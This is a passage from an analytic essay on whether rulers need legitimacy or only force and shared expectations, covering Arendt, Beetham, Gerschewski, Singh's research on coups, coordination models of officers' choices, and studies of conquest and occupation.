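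Arendt's evidence comes from revolutions. Governments have always been far better armed than their people, so if weapons decided the outcome, rebels would hardly ever succeed. The government's advantage lasts only while soldiers and police carry out orders. Once they stop, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. When student protests shook the French state in 1968, President de Gaulle went to see his generals at night. Arendt thinks he had to win their support with concessions, and would never have left Paris if he could simply have given them orders.

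Hannah Arendt concludes that "no government exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed," though she allows that robot soldiers could change this. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organized and stood by each other.

These examples support the claim that a ruler needs a group that will act together on his behalf, which is narrower than the claim people often take from Arendt. The group can be a small minority with purely selfish motives. The secret police and the slaveholders were on the rulers' side, and Arendt's explanation doesn't depend on what the slaves thought of their masters. She also says that power needs legitimacy, but she derives this from the group's original coming together, so it is different from a belief among the ruled that the ruler has a right to rule.

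She also concedes that violence can always destroy power, and that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. She considers foreign rule by sheer violence difficult but possible, although an invader will quickly look for local collaborators. Governments that have lost all their power can also survive for a long time if nobody tests them and they are lucky enough to avoid a war.

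This last concession makes her theory hard to refute, since a supporter can describe any hated government that lasts as one that nobody has tested yet. She is more specific about terror, which she says works by isolating people from each other. In its extreme form, it turns on the ruler's own supporters, including those who carried out earlier executions. She thinks Stalin's officials abandoned terror after his death because they saw that it would paralyse the whole country.

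### What it costs to compel people

Ruling without acceptance might be possible but ruinously expensive. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi calls the way most people pay tax "quasi-voluntary compliance". They choose to pay, but the state will punish them if it catches them evading. They are willing to pay as long as they think the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain and other taxpayers are keeping theirs. The state then needs to use force only against the rest.

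Suppose again that a ruler has a million subjects and needs one enforcer for every fifty people who must be compelled. Each subject owes $100 a year, and each enforcer costs $5,000 a year.

| Share who must be compelled | Enforcers needed | Cost of enforcers | Revenue left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | $5 million | $95 million |
| 50% | 10,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 100% | 20,000 | $100 million | nothing |

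The share can also rise by itself. People who were content to pay feel foolish when they learn that their neighbours are evading, so they stop paying too. The ruler then has to hire more enforcers as his revenue falls.

In the same table, a ruler still has $50 million to spend when half the country is unwilling to pay tax, and a ruler with an oilfield may not care about the tax at all. Quasi-voluntary compliance also does not amount to legitimacy. A taxpayer who thinks the president stole his office may pay because the roads get mended and everyone else pays. The cost argument therefore supports the claim that belief is useful but not necessary, and much of the saving would come from acquiescence.

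Refusal to obey threatens a ruler more when people act together. One officer may be able to deal with fifty scattered tax evaders in a year, but not with fifty people in the same street on the same afternoon. Ten thousand enforcers who are enough in a quiet year may therefore be far too few during a general strike.

Beetham adds that a ruler without legitimacy gets less done. He compares such a ruler to a teacher who spends the lesson keeping order because the pupils see no value in education. Poland's communist government could stop people from doing what they wanted, but when it repeatedly tried to reform the economy, it could not persuade them to put up with higher prices. President Jaruzelski said in May 1990 that his party's attempts had always met public resistance, whereas a government with the public's confidence could ask for sacrifices.

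As with slavery, how much this matters depends on the work. Early factory owners could rely on the threat of hunger until they needed better work and the workers organized. Then they had to recognize unions and bargain with them. Beetham thinks communist states needed legitimacy more than capitalist ones because the communist state was also the main employer, so idle or resentful workers damaged it directly.

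### Why belief among enforcers might matter

Weber thinks material interest, habit, affection and shared ideals are not dependable enough to hold a ruler's staff together. Normally, he thinks, there is also a belief in legitimacy.

A palace guard who serves for pay has a reason to leave when a rival offers more, and one who serves out of fear of his colleagues has a reason to leave when he sees them hesitate. A guard who thinks the ruler has a right to command him may stay in both cases, at least for a while.

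A group of believers can also keep people who don't believe obedient. In the garrison described earlier, the ruler falls if thirty of the hundred officers refuse an order. If seventy-one of them believe in his right to rule and would never refuse, the other twenty-nine can't bring him down, whatever rumours they hear. Knowing this, they will probably obey too. This is perhaps the best argument that enforcers must believe, because even if most obedience can come from expectations, something has to keep those expectations stable. But it shows only that believers make a regime safer, since seventy-one well-paid officers would protect the ruler just as well until somebody offered them more.

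Beetham thinks that even oaths of allegiance and special contracts can't stop the public's loss of faith in a modern ruler from affecting his staff, as the Shah discovered. When crowds refuse to go home, the soldiers have to decide whether to shoot them, so popular belief can matter even to a ruler who cares only about his army. The effect should be weaker if the soldiers are foreigners or belong to a minority that expects to suffer if the ruler falls.

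### Power that lacks legitimacy

Beetham argues that a government that has lost legitimacy can survive through rewards and punishments, but that it then has only one line of defence. If its force proves insufficient, or people come to think it has lost the will to use force, the government can fall very quickly. His main example is Eastern Europe in 1989, where the communist governments were doomed once the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that his troops would no longer intervene.

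Those who think force is enough also expect governments to fall when a foreign protector leaves. Beetham replies that they must still explain why these governments depended so heavily on the threat of invasion. He thinks it was because the governments had already lost their legitimacy. That seems right, but the governments had also lasted about forty years. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as success. For Beetham, stability means the ability to withstand shocks and failures, and a government can last a long time without it.

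*The three pillars of stability*, by the German political scientist Johannes Gerschewski (2013), combines most of these arguments. He thinks autocracies last because of legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation wins the support of ordinary citizens, who might otherwise rise up. Repression keeps the opposition from organizing, and co-optation ties generals and businessmen to the ruling elite so that they don't break away. He considers repression too costly to keep an autocracy stable by itself in the long run.

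Legitimation, repression and co-optation can each help the others. A general who has accepted a ministry is less likely to lead the opposition, and people's support is cheaper to buy if they already half believe in the ruler. Gerschewski thinks the main weakness is the relation between legitimation and repression. A government that claims to serve a great cause can use it to justify shooting demonstrators, but one that has promised only prosperity and order may find the shooting much harder to justify. He therefore expects autocracies to cluster in two stable combinations. Some governments combine an ideology, a strong party and harsh repression, while others rely on economic performance, favours spread through informal networks and subtler repression.

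His idea of legitimation includes efforts to win passive obedience or mere toleration, as well as belief in a right to rule. He also distinguishes diffuse support, which people give a regime for what it is or represents, from specific support, which they give in return for what it delivers. Mexico's ruling party won elections for decades with the help of voters who remembered years of growth, and lost the presidency in 2000 when younger voters who didn't remember that growth turned against it. This is good evidence that a ruler needs to deliver something, but the older voters may have supported the party out of self-interest.

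In this scheme, the ruler also controls his generals mostly by co-opting them, and a co-opted general weighs costs and benefits. Gerschewski cites a study of Burma's junta, which gave officers their own domains to profit from and collected incriminating evidence in case it needed to discipline them. The junta thus used pay and fear to control the people who, according to Weber, most need to believe in a ruler's legitimacy.

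Gerschewski admits that there is only anecdotal evidence that legitimation matters. Legitimacy is hard to measure. He suggests treating protests as a sign that it is low, but fear also keeps people from protesting. A researcher who doesn't correct for repression would therefore overestimate legitimacy in countries where people are afraid to protest.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, governments without legitimacy may look as stable as any others in quiet years, but a lost war or a deep recession should bring down more of them than of comparable governments that people consider rightful. Both sides expect such shocks to be dangerous, so a fair test has to compare governments that suffered similar shocks but differed in legitimacy beforehand.

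If every ruler needs acceptance, we should also see governments fall while still well armed because their enforcers have stopped obeying. Defections should be most likely when a ruler orders soldiers to fire on people like themselves, and less common where many of the officers believe in him. The case for force also predicts defections, but after missed pay or news that others are defecting, even if the officers' opinion of the ruler hasn't changed.

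Finally, hated rulers should spend more on policing than accepted ones, including on people to watch the police, and be able to cut this spending if they become accepted. Budgets are an imperfect guide to how much policing a ruler needs, since a rich or nervous ruler may hire more police than necessary.

Syria shows the view's appeal and its main gap. In April 2013, two years into an uprising, the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) applied Arendt's theory to President Bashar al-Assad, arguing that his violence had kept him in office but irreparably diminished his power. Assad fell in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive, as much of his army gave up without a serious fight. Arendt and Beetham would expect such a sudden collapse, though his Russian and Iranian protectors were also busy elsewhere. But it came more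 than eleven years after the essay, and neither theory gives a way to estimate how long such a ruler will last.

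## Whether a coup needs approval or only the expectation of success

The two sides disagree first about what it takes to seize power. Coups are useful evidence because there have been hundreds of them, most are over within days, and about half fail. If a usurper needs approval from the start, popular plotters should usually win and unpopular ones lose. If expectations are enough, plotters whom nobody likes can win by convincing the army that they are about to succeed.

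The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, the largest registry of coups, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. It also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41 percent. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, used the project's data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They found a success rate of 45 percent, counting the years in which a country had a coup instead of individual coups.

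Most of this research counts a coup as a success if the plotters hold power for a week. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used dataset, use the same threshold. The figures therefore measure whether plotters seize power and provide almost no information about whether they keep it.

### Battle, election or bandwagon

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail. He compiled a dataset of 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on about 300 hours of interviews with participants, many of them in Ghana. He compared three models of what happens during a coup.

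In the first model, a coup is a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* takes roughly this view, stressing secrecy, speed and good intelligence. Singh objects that both sides belong to the same country and want to rule it, so neither wants to ruin it with a civil war. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) explains that this makes both sides reluctant to use much force, and that the losing side usually surrenders or flees.

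A second view treats a coup as an election with very few voters. Officers back whichever side they think is right, and the side with more support wins. Orbach once heard a historian describe the attempt to overthrow Hitler on July 20, 1944 as the last ballot in Nazi Germany, in which only the generals voted and almost all of them voted for Hitler. But most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They said they wanted to be on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers' lives. However, the interviews took place years later, and an officer who backed an unpopular junta has an obvious reason to say he did it to protect his soldiers.

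Singh prefers the third model, in which a coup is a coordination game and each officer joins the side he expects the others to join. In this model, public opinion is a poor guide to whether a coup will work, or even whether anyone will try one. A political scientist writing for Good Authority argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed that an overwhelming majority of its citizens rejected military rule. After Singh replied, she decided she had been totally wrong to rely on the polls.

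If officers join the side they expect to win, plotters can succeed by appearing to have won already. Singh calls this "making a fact". The plotters capture the main radio or television station and announce that the government has fallen, that the army is behind them and that any resistance is minor. Arguing that their cause is just would waste airtime. Officers who believe the announcement join the coup, which gives the plotters the military support they claimed to have.

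Singh finds that coups by top commanders succeed most often, coups from the middle ranks less often, and mutinies by low-ranking soldiers least often. Other generals will believe a general who calls to say that everyone has agreed, but a lieutenant has to bluff people who have never heard of him. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, used new data and likewise found that coups from the top of the hierarchy are much more likely to succeed.

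Niger has recently had both a successful coup and a failed one. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. On August 29, 2026, soldiers including junior officers and frontline troops tried to overthrow Tchiani. Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, reports that state television went off the air for just over an hour and that the presidential guard drove the attackers back from the palace. A diplomatic source said the guard then retook an air base with Russian help.

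The rebels had grievances. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes heavy losses to jihadists, shortages of supplies and an earlier mutiny in which soldiers detained the senior officers sent to negotiate with them. This discontent helps explain why soldiers rebelled, but they still failed to take the capital. The battle model explains their failure at least as well as Singh's does, since the guard was well placed and had foreign help.

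Rank is a general problem for Singh's theory because it correlates with many other things. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that the statistical evidence rests on only two correlations, those of coup success with rank and with the outcomes of past coups. Generals may succeed more often simply because they command more troops.

### Accra and Moscow

In April 1967 a young lieutenant, Samuel Arthur, led a small force into Accra to overthrow Ghana's ruling junta, the National Liberation Council. Singh thinks Arthur came close to succeeding. The plotters controlled what people heard, and in the resulting "fog of coup" senior officers were reluctant to oppose them. Then some mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters.

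The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, finds this an odd example for Singh to choose, because military loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. The case partly supports both Rabinowitz and Singh. A lieutenant's bluff paralysed officers who vastly outranked him, which is hard to explain if coups are battles or elections. But the bluff failed against officers who were willing to act. They may have been loyal to the junta or just worked out how few men Arthur had, and they would have behaved the same way in either case.

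The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a harder test because the plotters seemed to have every advantage. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had the support of top military commanders, and had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building in Moscow with far less force.

According to Singh, Yeltsin won by making people expect the coup to fail. His side spread the message that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but it made the plotters doubt that their troops would obey. They called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

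This is good evidence against the battle model, and it also shows that high rank does not guarantee success. It is weaker evidence against the election model. Yeltsin had won a popular election two months earlier, and thousands of people had come to defend the parliament, which made it easier to believe a rumour that soldiers would refuse to fire on him. Approval could therefore have decided the outcome by changing what the plotters expected, even if no officer acted on his own political views.

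### One officer's choice

A simple calculation shows how approval and expectations combine. An officer must choose a side in a coup that he thinks will succeed with probability *p*. He loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side, whether as a rebel in a failed coup or a loyalist in a successful one, and he gains 2 if he acts on his convictions.

If he opposes the coup, joining it gives him −10(1 − *p*), because he suffers only if it fails. Staying loyal gives him 2 − 10*p*. He joins when

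−10(1 − *p*) > 2 − 10*p*

which simplifies to 20*p* > 12, so he joins once he thinks the chance of success is above 60 percent.

If he favours the coup, the 2 moves to the other side. He joins when

2 − 10(1 − *p*) > −10*p*

or 20*p* > 8, which means a chance of success above 40 percent. An officer with no opinion joins above 50 percent.

Approval or disapproval therefore moves the threshold by ten points, which expectations can easily outweigh. An army that unanimously opposes the coup will join it if everyone puts its chances at 70 percent, and an army that unanimously favours it will stay in barracks if everyone puts them at 30 percent. Officers' convictions affect their choice only when they think the chances are between 40 and 60 percent.

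That conclusion depends on officers placing little value on acting on their convictions. If doing so were worth 10 to them instead of 2, an officer who opposed the coup would not join even if he were certain it would succeed. A few such officers in key positions could make the coup fail.

The calculation also leaves out where *p* comes from. If plotters could set it at will by broadcasting, approval would hardly matter, but officers also have information of their own. Baker and colleagues use a model called a global game to deal with this. In their model, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least θ, which measures the strength of the regime. Nobody knows θ exactly, and each person has a slightly different impression of it. When these impressions are very accurate, only one outcome is possible for any given θ. The coup succeeds if

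θ ≤ *b* / (1 + *b*)

where *b* is what a participant gains from success, measured against what he loses from failure.

To see where this formula comes from, suppose the officer's impression of the regime leaves him exactly undecided. He can't tell whether his colleagues' impressions are more or less encouraging than his, so he treats every level of participation from none to all as equally likely. The chance that enough of them join is then 1 − θ. An officer who opposes the coup needs that chance to be at least 60 percent, so θ can be at most 40 percent. One who favours it needs only a 40 percent chance, so θ can be as high as 60 percent.

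In this theory, a coup that needs only a quarter of the army will succeed even if every officer dislikes it, and one that needs three-quarters will fail even if they all want it. If it needs half, the officers' approval decides the outcome. Approval therefore matters more than in Singh's account, which concludes that ideology doesn't matter, because a popular coup in the middle range needs no broadcast to succeed. Real officers may not reason this way, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have found only limited support for the theory.

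Their data don't settle the matter either. The economy grew by an average of 1.9 percent in years without a coup and 0.2 percent in years with a failed one, and it shrank by an average of 2.1 percent in years with a successful one. A recession can make officers think the government deserves to fall, but it can also leave the government unable to pay them.

### Why about half of coups succeed

In *When Coups Win*, an economics working paper, Capozza (2026) argues that the success rate of coups reflects the odds plotters require before they act, not how hard coups are. Plotters choose when to act, and they do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. Suppose they would gain 10 by winning and lose 10 by failing. They will act as soon as their chances reach 50 percent, so about half of their coups will succeed. If governments then become harder to overthrow, fewer plots will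 reach 50 percent, but those that do will succeed as often as before.

This fits the long-run pattern. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, and four or five a year since 2010. Baker and colleagues also find that the success rate has stayed comparatively stable as attempts have become rarer. If Capozza is right, a success rate of one-half is no evidence that coups without approval are either easy or hard.

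His argument suggests another explanation for the effect of rank. A general has more to lose than a lieutenant, so he should wait for better odds. Generals' coups would then succeed more often even if generals were no better at persuading people that they had won. Capozza does not think firepower explains the effect, since he finds that the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates. In his model, a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and adding more people contributes nothing.

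Capozza also considers what the winners do to the losers. In the officer's calculation, both kinds of loser paid 10. Suppose instead that a rebel in a failed coup still loses 10, but that victorious plotters treat officers who stayed loyal either more gently or more harshly:

| What a loyal officer loses if the coup succeeds | Opposes the coup: joins above | No opinion: joins above | Favours the coup: joins above |
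|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (early retirement) | never joins | 83% | 67% |
| 10 (prison) | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 (execution, and his family suffers too) | 30% | 25% | 20% |

Plotters who frighten officers can recruit even those who hate them and think the coup will probably fail. In the bottom row, approval still makes a difference of ten points between the officer who opposes the coup and the one who favours it, but a threat has moved both of them much further than that. Capozza therefore treats a reputation for savagery as an asset in a coup, because it makes officers hurry to join instead of waiting for others to take the risk.

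He thinks being feared helps a junta only up to a point. Purges hurt whoever carries them out, and eventually officers will see no benefit in helping a junta they fear so much. Terror can also protect a sitting government, but only if it is selective. Indiscriminate terror brings governments down, presumably because officers have little to gain from loyalty if the ruler may shoot them anyway.

### When nobody believes the announcement

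Singh's dataset starts in 1950, and seven of the eight coups he studies in depth took place in Ghana. Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese armies, thinks this is why Singh underrates belief.

On the afternoon of July 20, 1944, the German conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them. This swayed many officers while nobody knew whether Hitler was dead, much as Singh would expect. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations, and late that afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive. The conspirators kept claiming universal support, but the claim was no longer credible. Both sides had assumed from the start that soldiers who admired Hitler would not follow their generals against him while he lived.

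An officer who didn't admire Hitler could still draw the same conclusion if he thought enough other people did. Their belief in Hitler's right to command them determined which claims of victory the officer could take seriously.

In Japan in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's senior leaders were divided, and those who sympathized with the coup prevailed for a few hours. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress it and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels. The rebels regarded the emperor as divine and claimed to be rescuing him from traitorous advisers, so after his order nobody with influence could support them. The generals still took three days to end the coup because they wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

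The emperor's order made joining the rebels unacceptable to officers who revered him, whatever the coup's chance of success. It also showed every other officer that the coup was about to fail, but only because so many people felt they could not defy the emperor. This is therefore probably the best case for the claim that a seizure of power can depend on legitimacy.

Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is a less clear case. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and had a newscaster read out their statement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to capture, appeared on another channel by telephone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) blame its failure on the plotters' lack of political support, popular support and access to the media. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*,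 Singh put more weight on the anonymity of the statement, which left other officers with no idea who was behind the coup.

Each explanation is plausible, and they overlap, since a crowd around a tank shows the officers inside that the coup is in trouble. Singh's version is hard to test after the fact, because anyone who looks for flaws in a failed coup's announcement will almost always find them. A fairer test would have people rate the announcements without knowing which coups succeeded.

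*If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, finds that they are more likely to succeed when the plotters capture the leader. It also suggests that a separate presidential guard makes capture less likely. The finding about capture supports the battle model, because a captured leader can't command his troops. But it also fits the view that coups depend on expectations of success, because he can't call a television station to say he is still in charge.

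### Is legitimacy just a shared expectation?

Some people would say this disagreement rests on a false choice, because legitimacy is itself an expectation about whom others will obey. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, takes this view in *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021). He defines an outcome as legitimate if people broadly accept it and do their part to bring it about because each expects everyone else to do the same.

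His main example is the 2020 takeover of a blockchain called Steem, whose tokens carried votes. The entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, along with about a fifth of the tokens. Users had long understood that the company would not vote with those tokens, but Sun, with the help of tokens held by exchanges, won enough votes to control the system. The users then copied the whole ledger to a new blockchain, left out the tokens that Sun and his allies had used, and moved there. Sun had complete control of Steem under its rules, but many people were no longer using it.

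Buterin says an outcome can become legitimate because it seems fair, comes from an accepted process, continues what was accepted before, produces good results, or was chosen with people's participation. He also includes "legitimacy by brute force", in which someone convinces everyone that he is too strong to resist, and each person submits because he expects the others to be too scared to fight. A coup plotter who makes his success look certain does this. Every successful coup is therefore legitimate on Buterin's definition for as long as it works.

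Both sides could accept that, because the definition counts acquiescence as legitimacy. An officer who thinks the new president is a criminal, and obeys only because he expects others to obey, would count as treating the president as legitimate. The definition therefore does little to settle whether plotters need anyone to believe in their right to rule.

Buterin's list is more useful than his definition. An expectation based on brute force should vanish on news that the strongman is losing, whereas one based on an accepted process may survive, because some people will keep obeying for their own reasons and others will know this. Buterin says an outcome is more likely to lose its legitimacy later if enough people find it horrible. Private opinion therefore still matters in his account, although his definition leaves it out. His example probably exaggerates how much it matters, because Steem's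 users could easily leave by copying the blockchain, and citizens can't escape a junta by copying their country.

The two kinds of expectation are hard to separate in past coups. Singh finds that a country's earlier successful coups make new ones more likely to succeed, which he attributes to officers' estimates of the odds. But people in such countries may also have come to see a coup as an acceptable way to replace a bad government. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that any explanation has to begin with this difference between countries. Where bloodless coups are routine, officers are following a familiar practice, but Augusto Pinochet's 1973 coup in Chile succeeded even though it broke completely with what Chileans considered legitimate.

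### The authority that plotters already have

A private who follows his colonel to the television station during a coup goes because he is used to obeying orders, and he has probably not estimated the coup's chances. The German conspirators of 1944 relied on this habit of obedience. They sent their instructions through army channels, using an existing emergency plan called Valkyrie, and some units carried them out without knowing that they were taking part in a coup.

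Plotters begin with subordinates who accept the plotters' right to give orders, because the plotters hold rank in an institution that people already obey. The coup itself may need no approval, but it relies on acceptance that the army built up over years. This also helps explain why generals have an advantage over lieutenants, who have less of this authority.

The data can't show how coup attempts without state insiders would fare, because the definitions exclude them. Singh counts an event as a coup attempt only if some part of the state's military, police or security forces takes part, and he excludes mercenary attacks, popular protests and revolutions. Powell and Thyne require the plotters to be soldiers or other elites within the state apparatus. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) catalogues the leaders of 474 coups. Most were soldiers, senior officers were the largest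 group, and only a small number were civilians. The success rate of about one-half therefore applies to insiders who thought the risk worth taking. An outsider would first have to find soldiers willing to take orders from him.

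## Whether conquerors can rule people who reject them

Unlike an outsider plotting a coup, a foreign conqueror already commands an army. His difficulty comes after he has won, when he has to get what he came for even though most of the people he has conquered think he has no right to be there.

### Land with hardly anyone on it

Russian troops occupied Crimea in February 2014, and Russia annexed it the next month. Russia acted without first telling Ukraine to hand over the peninsula or face war, gambling that nobody would fight to take it back. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2017) found that states usually take land this way. His count for 1918 to 2016 includes 112 seizures by fait accompli and only thirteen cases in which a publicly declared threat got another state to give up territory.

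These totals count each case equally, though some cases are much bigger than others. In 1938, for example, Hitler obtained the Sudetenland, home to about three million people, by threatening war. The totals also leave out private threats, and they aren't success rates, because the thirteen don't include governments that made threats and got nothing.

A fait accompli is also safest where there are few people to rule. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid war, and they have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison. (Crimea, with about two million people and thousands of Ukrainian troops, was an exception.) These small seizures have not declined, so governments seem to be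 avoiding war rather than giving up on taking land. Altman uses this finding to dispute other scholars' view that conquest declined because of a norm that borders are inviolable.

Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts to take territory between 1918 and 2024 and traces many wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that states seize territory more often to be seen seizing it than for its material or ethnic value.

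Whether a land grab lasts depends more on whether the government that lost the land accepts it than on whether the people living there do. This supports the case for force, but only narrowly. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the roughly 1,800 islanders overwhelmingly wanted to stay British. Their wishes didn't keep the Argentine army out, and it stayed until a British task force removed it ten weeks later.

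### What Germany got out of France

Some conquerors want what the population can produce. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, and the Japanese and Soviet empires. He concluded that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can exploit modern peoples very profitably, although many scholars thought nationalism had made them too troublesome to exploit.

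Liberman compares the share of output that a conquering government takes from the conquered economy with the share it can mobilize from its own. If a government can devote half of its own country's output to a war and takes a quarter of the conquered country's, each captured factory is worth about half as much to it as a similar one at home. Liberman considers it a conservative estimate that a vassal is worth half as much as a committed ally.

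France paid on roughly this scale. The armistice of June 1940 made it pay for the occupying army, and Germany charged far more than the army cost. The economic historian Eugene White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, puts the payments at over a quarter of French GDP a year. Over four years, that adds up to about one full year's output. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* puts Germany's own reparations after the First World War, which Hitler used to justify the Second, at 83 percent of one year's output, spread over 1923 to 1931. The economists whose research the article describes think France's payments were probably about the most anyone can extract from a country while leaving its state intact.

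White attributes the steady flow to the general collaboration of the remaining French elite and the "passive acquiescence" of most other people. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) reports that Liberman found the same pattern across western Europe, which contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians, Yugoslavs or Greeks did. Western Europe was richer, but Liberman thinks development also makes people easier to coerce. A factory worker in Lyon needed wages, a ration card and coal that came by rail, all of which the authorities could cut off, while a shepherd in Montenegro could feed himself. This counts against Beetham's view that a ruler who wants good work needs legitimacy, although four years is a short test.

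But France is a poor example of rule without legitimacy. The Germans ruled it largely through Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War to whom the French parliament had voted full powers in July 1940 by 569 votes to 80. Enough officials believed in Pétain's right to rule that Hitler needed hardly any French people to believe in his own. A tax inspector could collect money for Germany while believing that he was serving the lawful government of France. French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in July 1942, most of whom died in Auschwitz.

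Others collaborated because they thought Germany would win. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (2018), Matthew Kocher, Adria Lawrence and Nuno Monteiro argue that the French right expected this and saw the French left as a worse enemy than Germany. Resistance grew when Germany began losing the war and drafting Frenchmen to work in its factories. Many young men went into hiding to avoid the draft.

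Liberman wrote that occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis if the German army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies had not intervened. Reviewing Liberman's book for Times Higher Education, Alex Danchev objected that conquerors keep provoking such interventions, so conquest doesn't pay in the end. Liberman had already noted that German, Japanese and Soviet expansion each provoked a powerful opposing coalition. They differ over how to count the costs of conquest, but neither gives the conquered population much credit for ending it.

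Conquest may be less profitable than it was in 1940. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) argues that the benefits of conquest have declined significantly in the most advanced economies because companies now spread production across many countries. An army that captures a chip factory still needs machines, chemicals and software from abroad to run it.

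### Control first, collaboration afterwards

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Kalyvas explains why civilians come to help whichever army controls their village, even if they sympathized with the other side at first. An army that fully controls a village can protect people who help it and punish people who help its enemies, so even its opponents find it prudent to pay its taxes and answer its questions.

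To punish the right people, though, the army depends on villagers to tell it who did what. Where the two sides are evenly matched, potential informers keep quiet for fear of reprisals from the other side. Where one side dominates but isn't secure, people dare to inform, and there are still enemies to inform on. Kalyvas therefore predicted that armies would kill particular suspects most often in places they mostly controlled, and seldom where control was evenly divided. The evidence he collected from villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece under German occupation in 1943 and 1944, broadly fitted this prediction.

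An army without informers tends to punish whoever is at hand. Kalyvas thinks this usually backfires, because people who expect to be shot whether or not they help the rebels may as well help them.

This account favours the case for force because it doesn't require anyone to believe that anyone has a right to rule. But the army still depends on local cooperation, even if that means people denouncing their neighbours over old land disputes. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since an army may control a village because the villagers already supported it.

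### Leaving the locals in charge

If local officials make an occupation easier, an occupier should meet less resistance where he leaves more of the government to them. This is hard to test by comparing places, because occupiers tend to hand over power where it is already quiet. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, the political scientists Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller (2014) compared French towns near the line drawn by the 1940 armistice. The German military ruled the zone north of the line, and Pétain's government ran the zone south of it from the town of Vichy. Ferwerda and Miller argued that the line's exact path was locally arbitrary, so towns just north of it should have been much like towns just south of it. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side.

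Their explanation is co-optation. Political groups with a share in the Vichy government resisted less, while violent resistance was higher in areas dominated by the groups it shut out. If so, the local government reduced resistance mainly by bargaining with its own supporters.

Kocher and Monteiro disputed the design, arguing that the Germans had placed the line to keep important railways on their own side. Because the Resistance often attacked railways, they argued, the German zone would have had more sabotage whoever governed it. Ferwerda and Miller replied that the difference remains after accounting for the railways. French officials answering to Vichy also worked in both zones, and German troops occupied both from November 1942. The comparison is therefore between more and less French authority, which makes it harder to know what caused any difference in sabotage.

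The sociologist Michael Hechter thinks that foreign rule can become fully legitimate. In *Alien Rule* (2013), he argues that people will accept foreign rulers who provide order, justice and other public goods effectively and distribute them fairly. He thinks people usually resent foreign rulers because those rulers seldom have reason to govern well. In one of his examples, the feuding clans of medieval Genoa would not submit to each other, so they hired a nobleman from another city to govern them.

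Hechter also compares Taiwan and Korea under Japanese rule. Both resisted at first, but Koreans went on resisting more than the Taiwanese did, which he attributes to Japan's fairer and more effective government in Taiwan. Another explanation is that Koreans had a state of their own to want back, since Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been a Chinese province that China ceded in 1895. Genoa isn't much like a conquest either, since the Genoese chose their foreign ruler and his term was short. Still, Hechter's argument implies that a foreign ruler can be legitimate, and that a conqueror who wants legitimacy has to give up some of what he could otherwise take.

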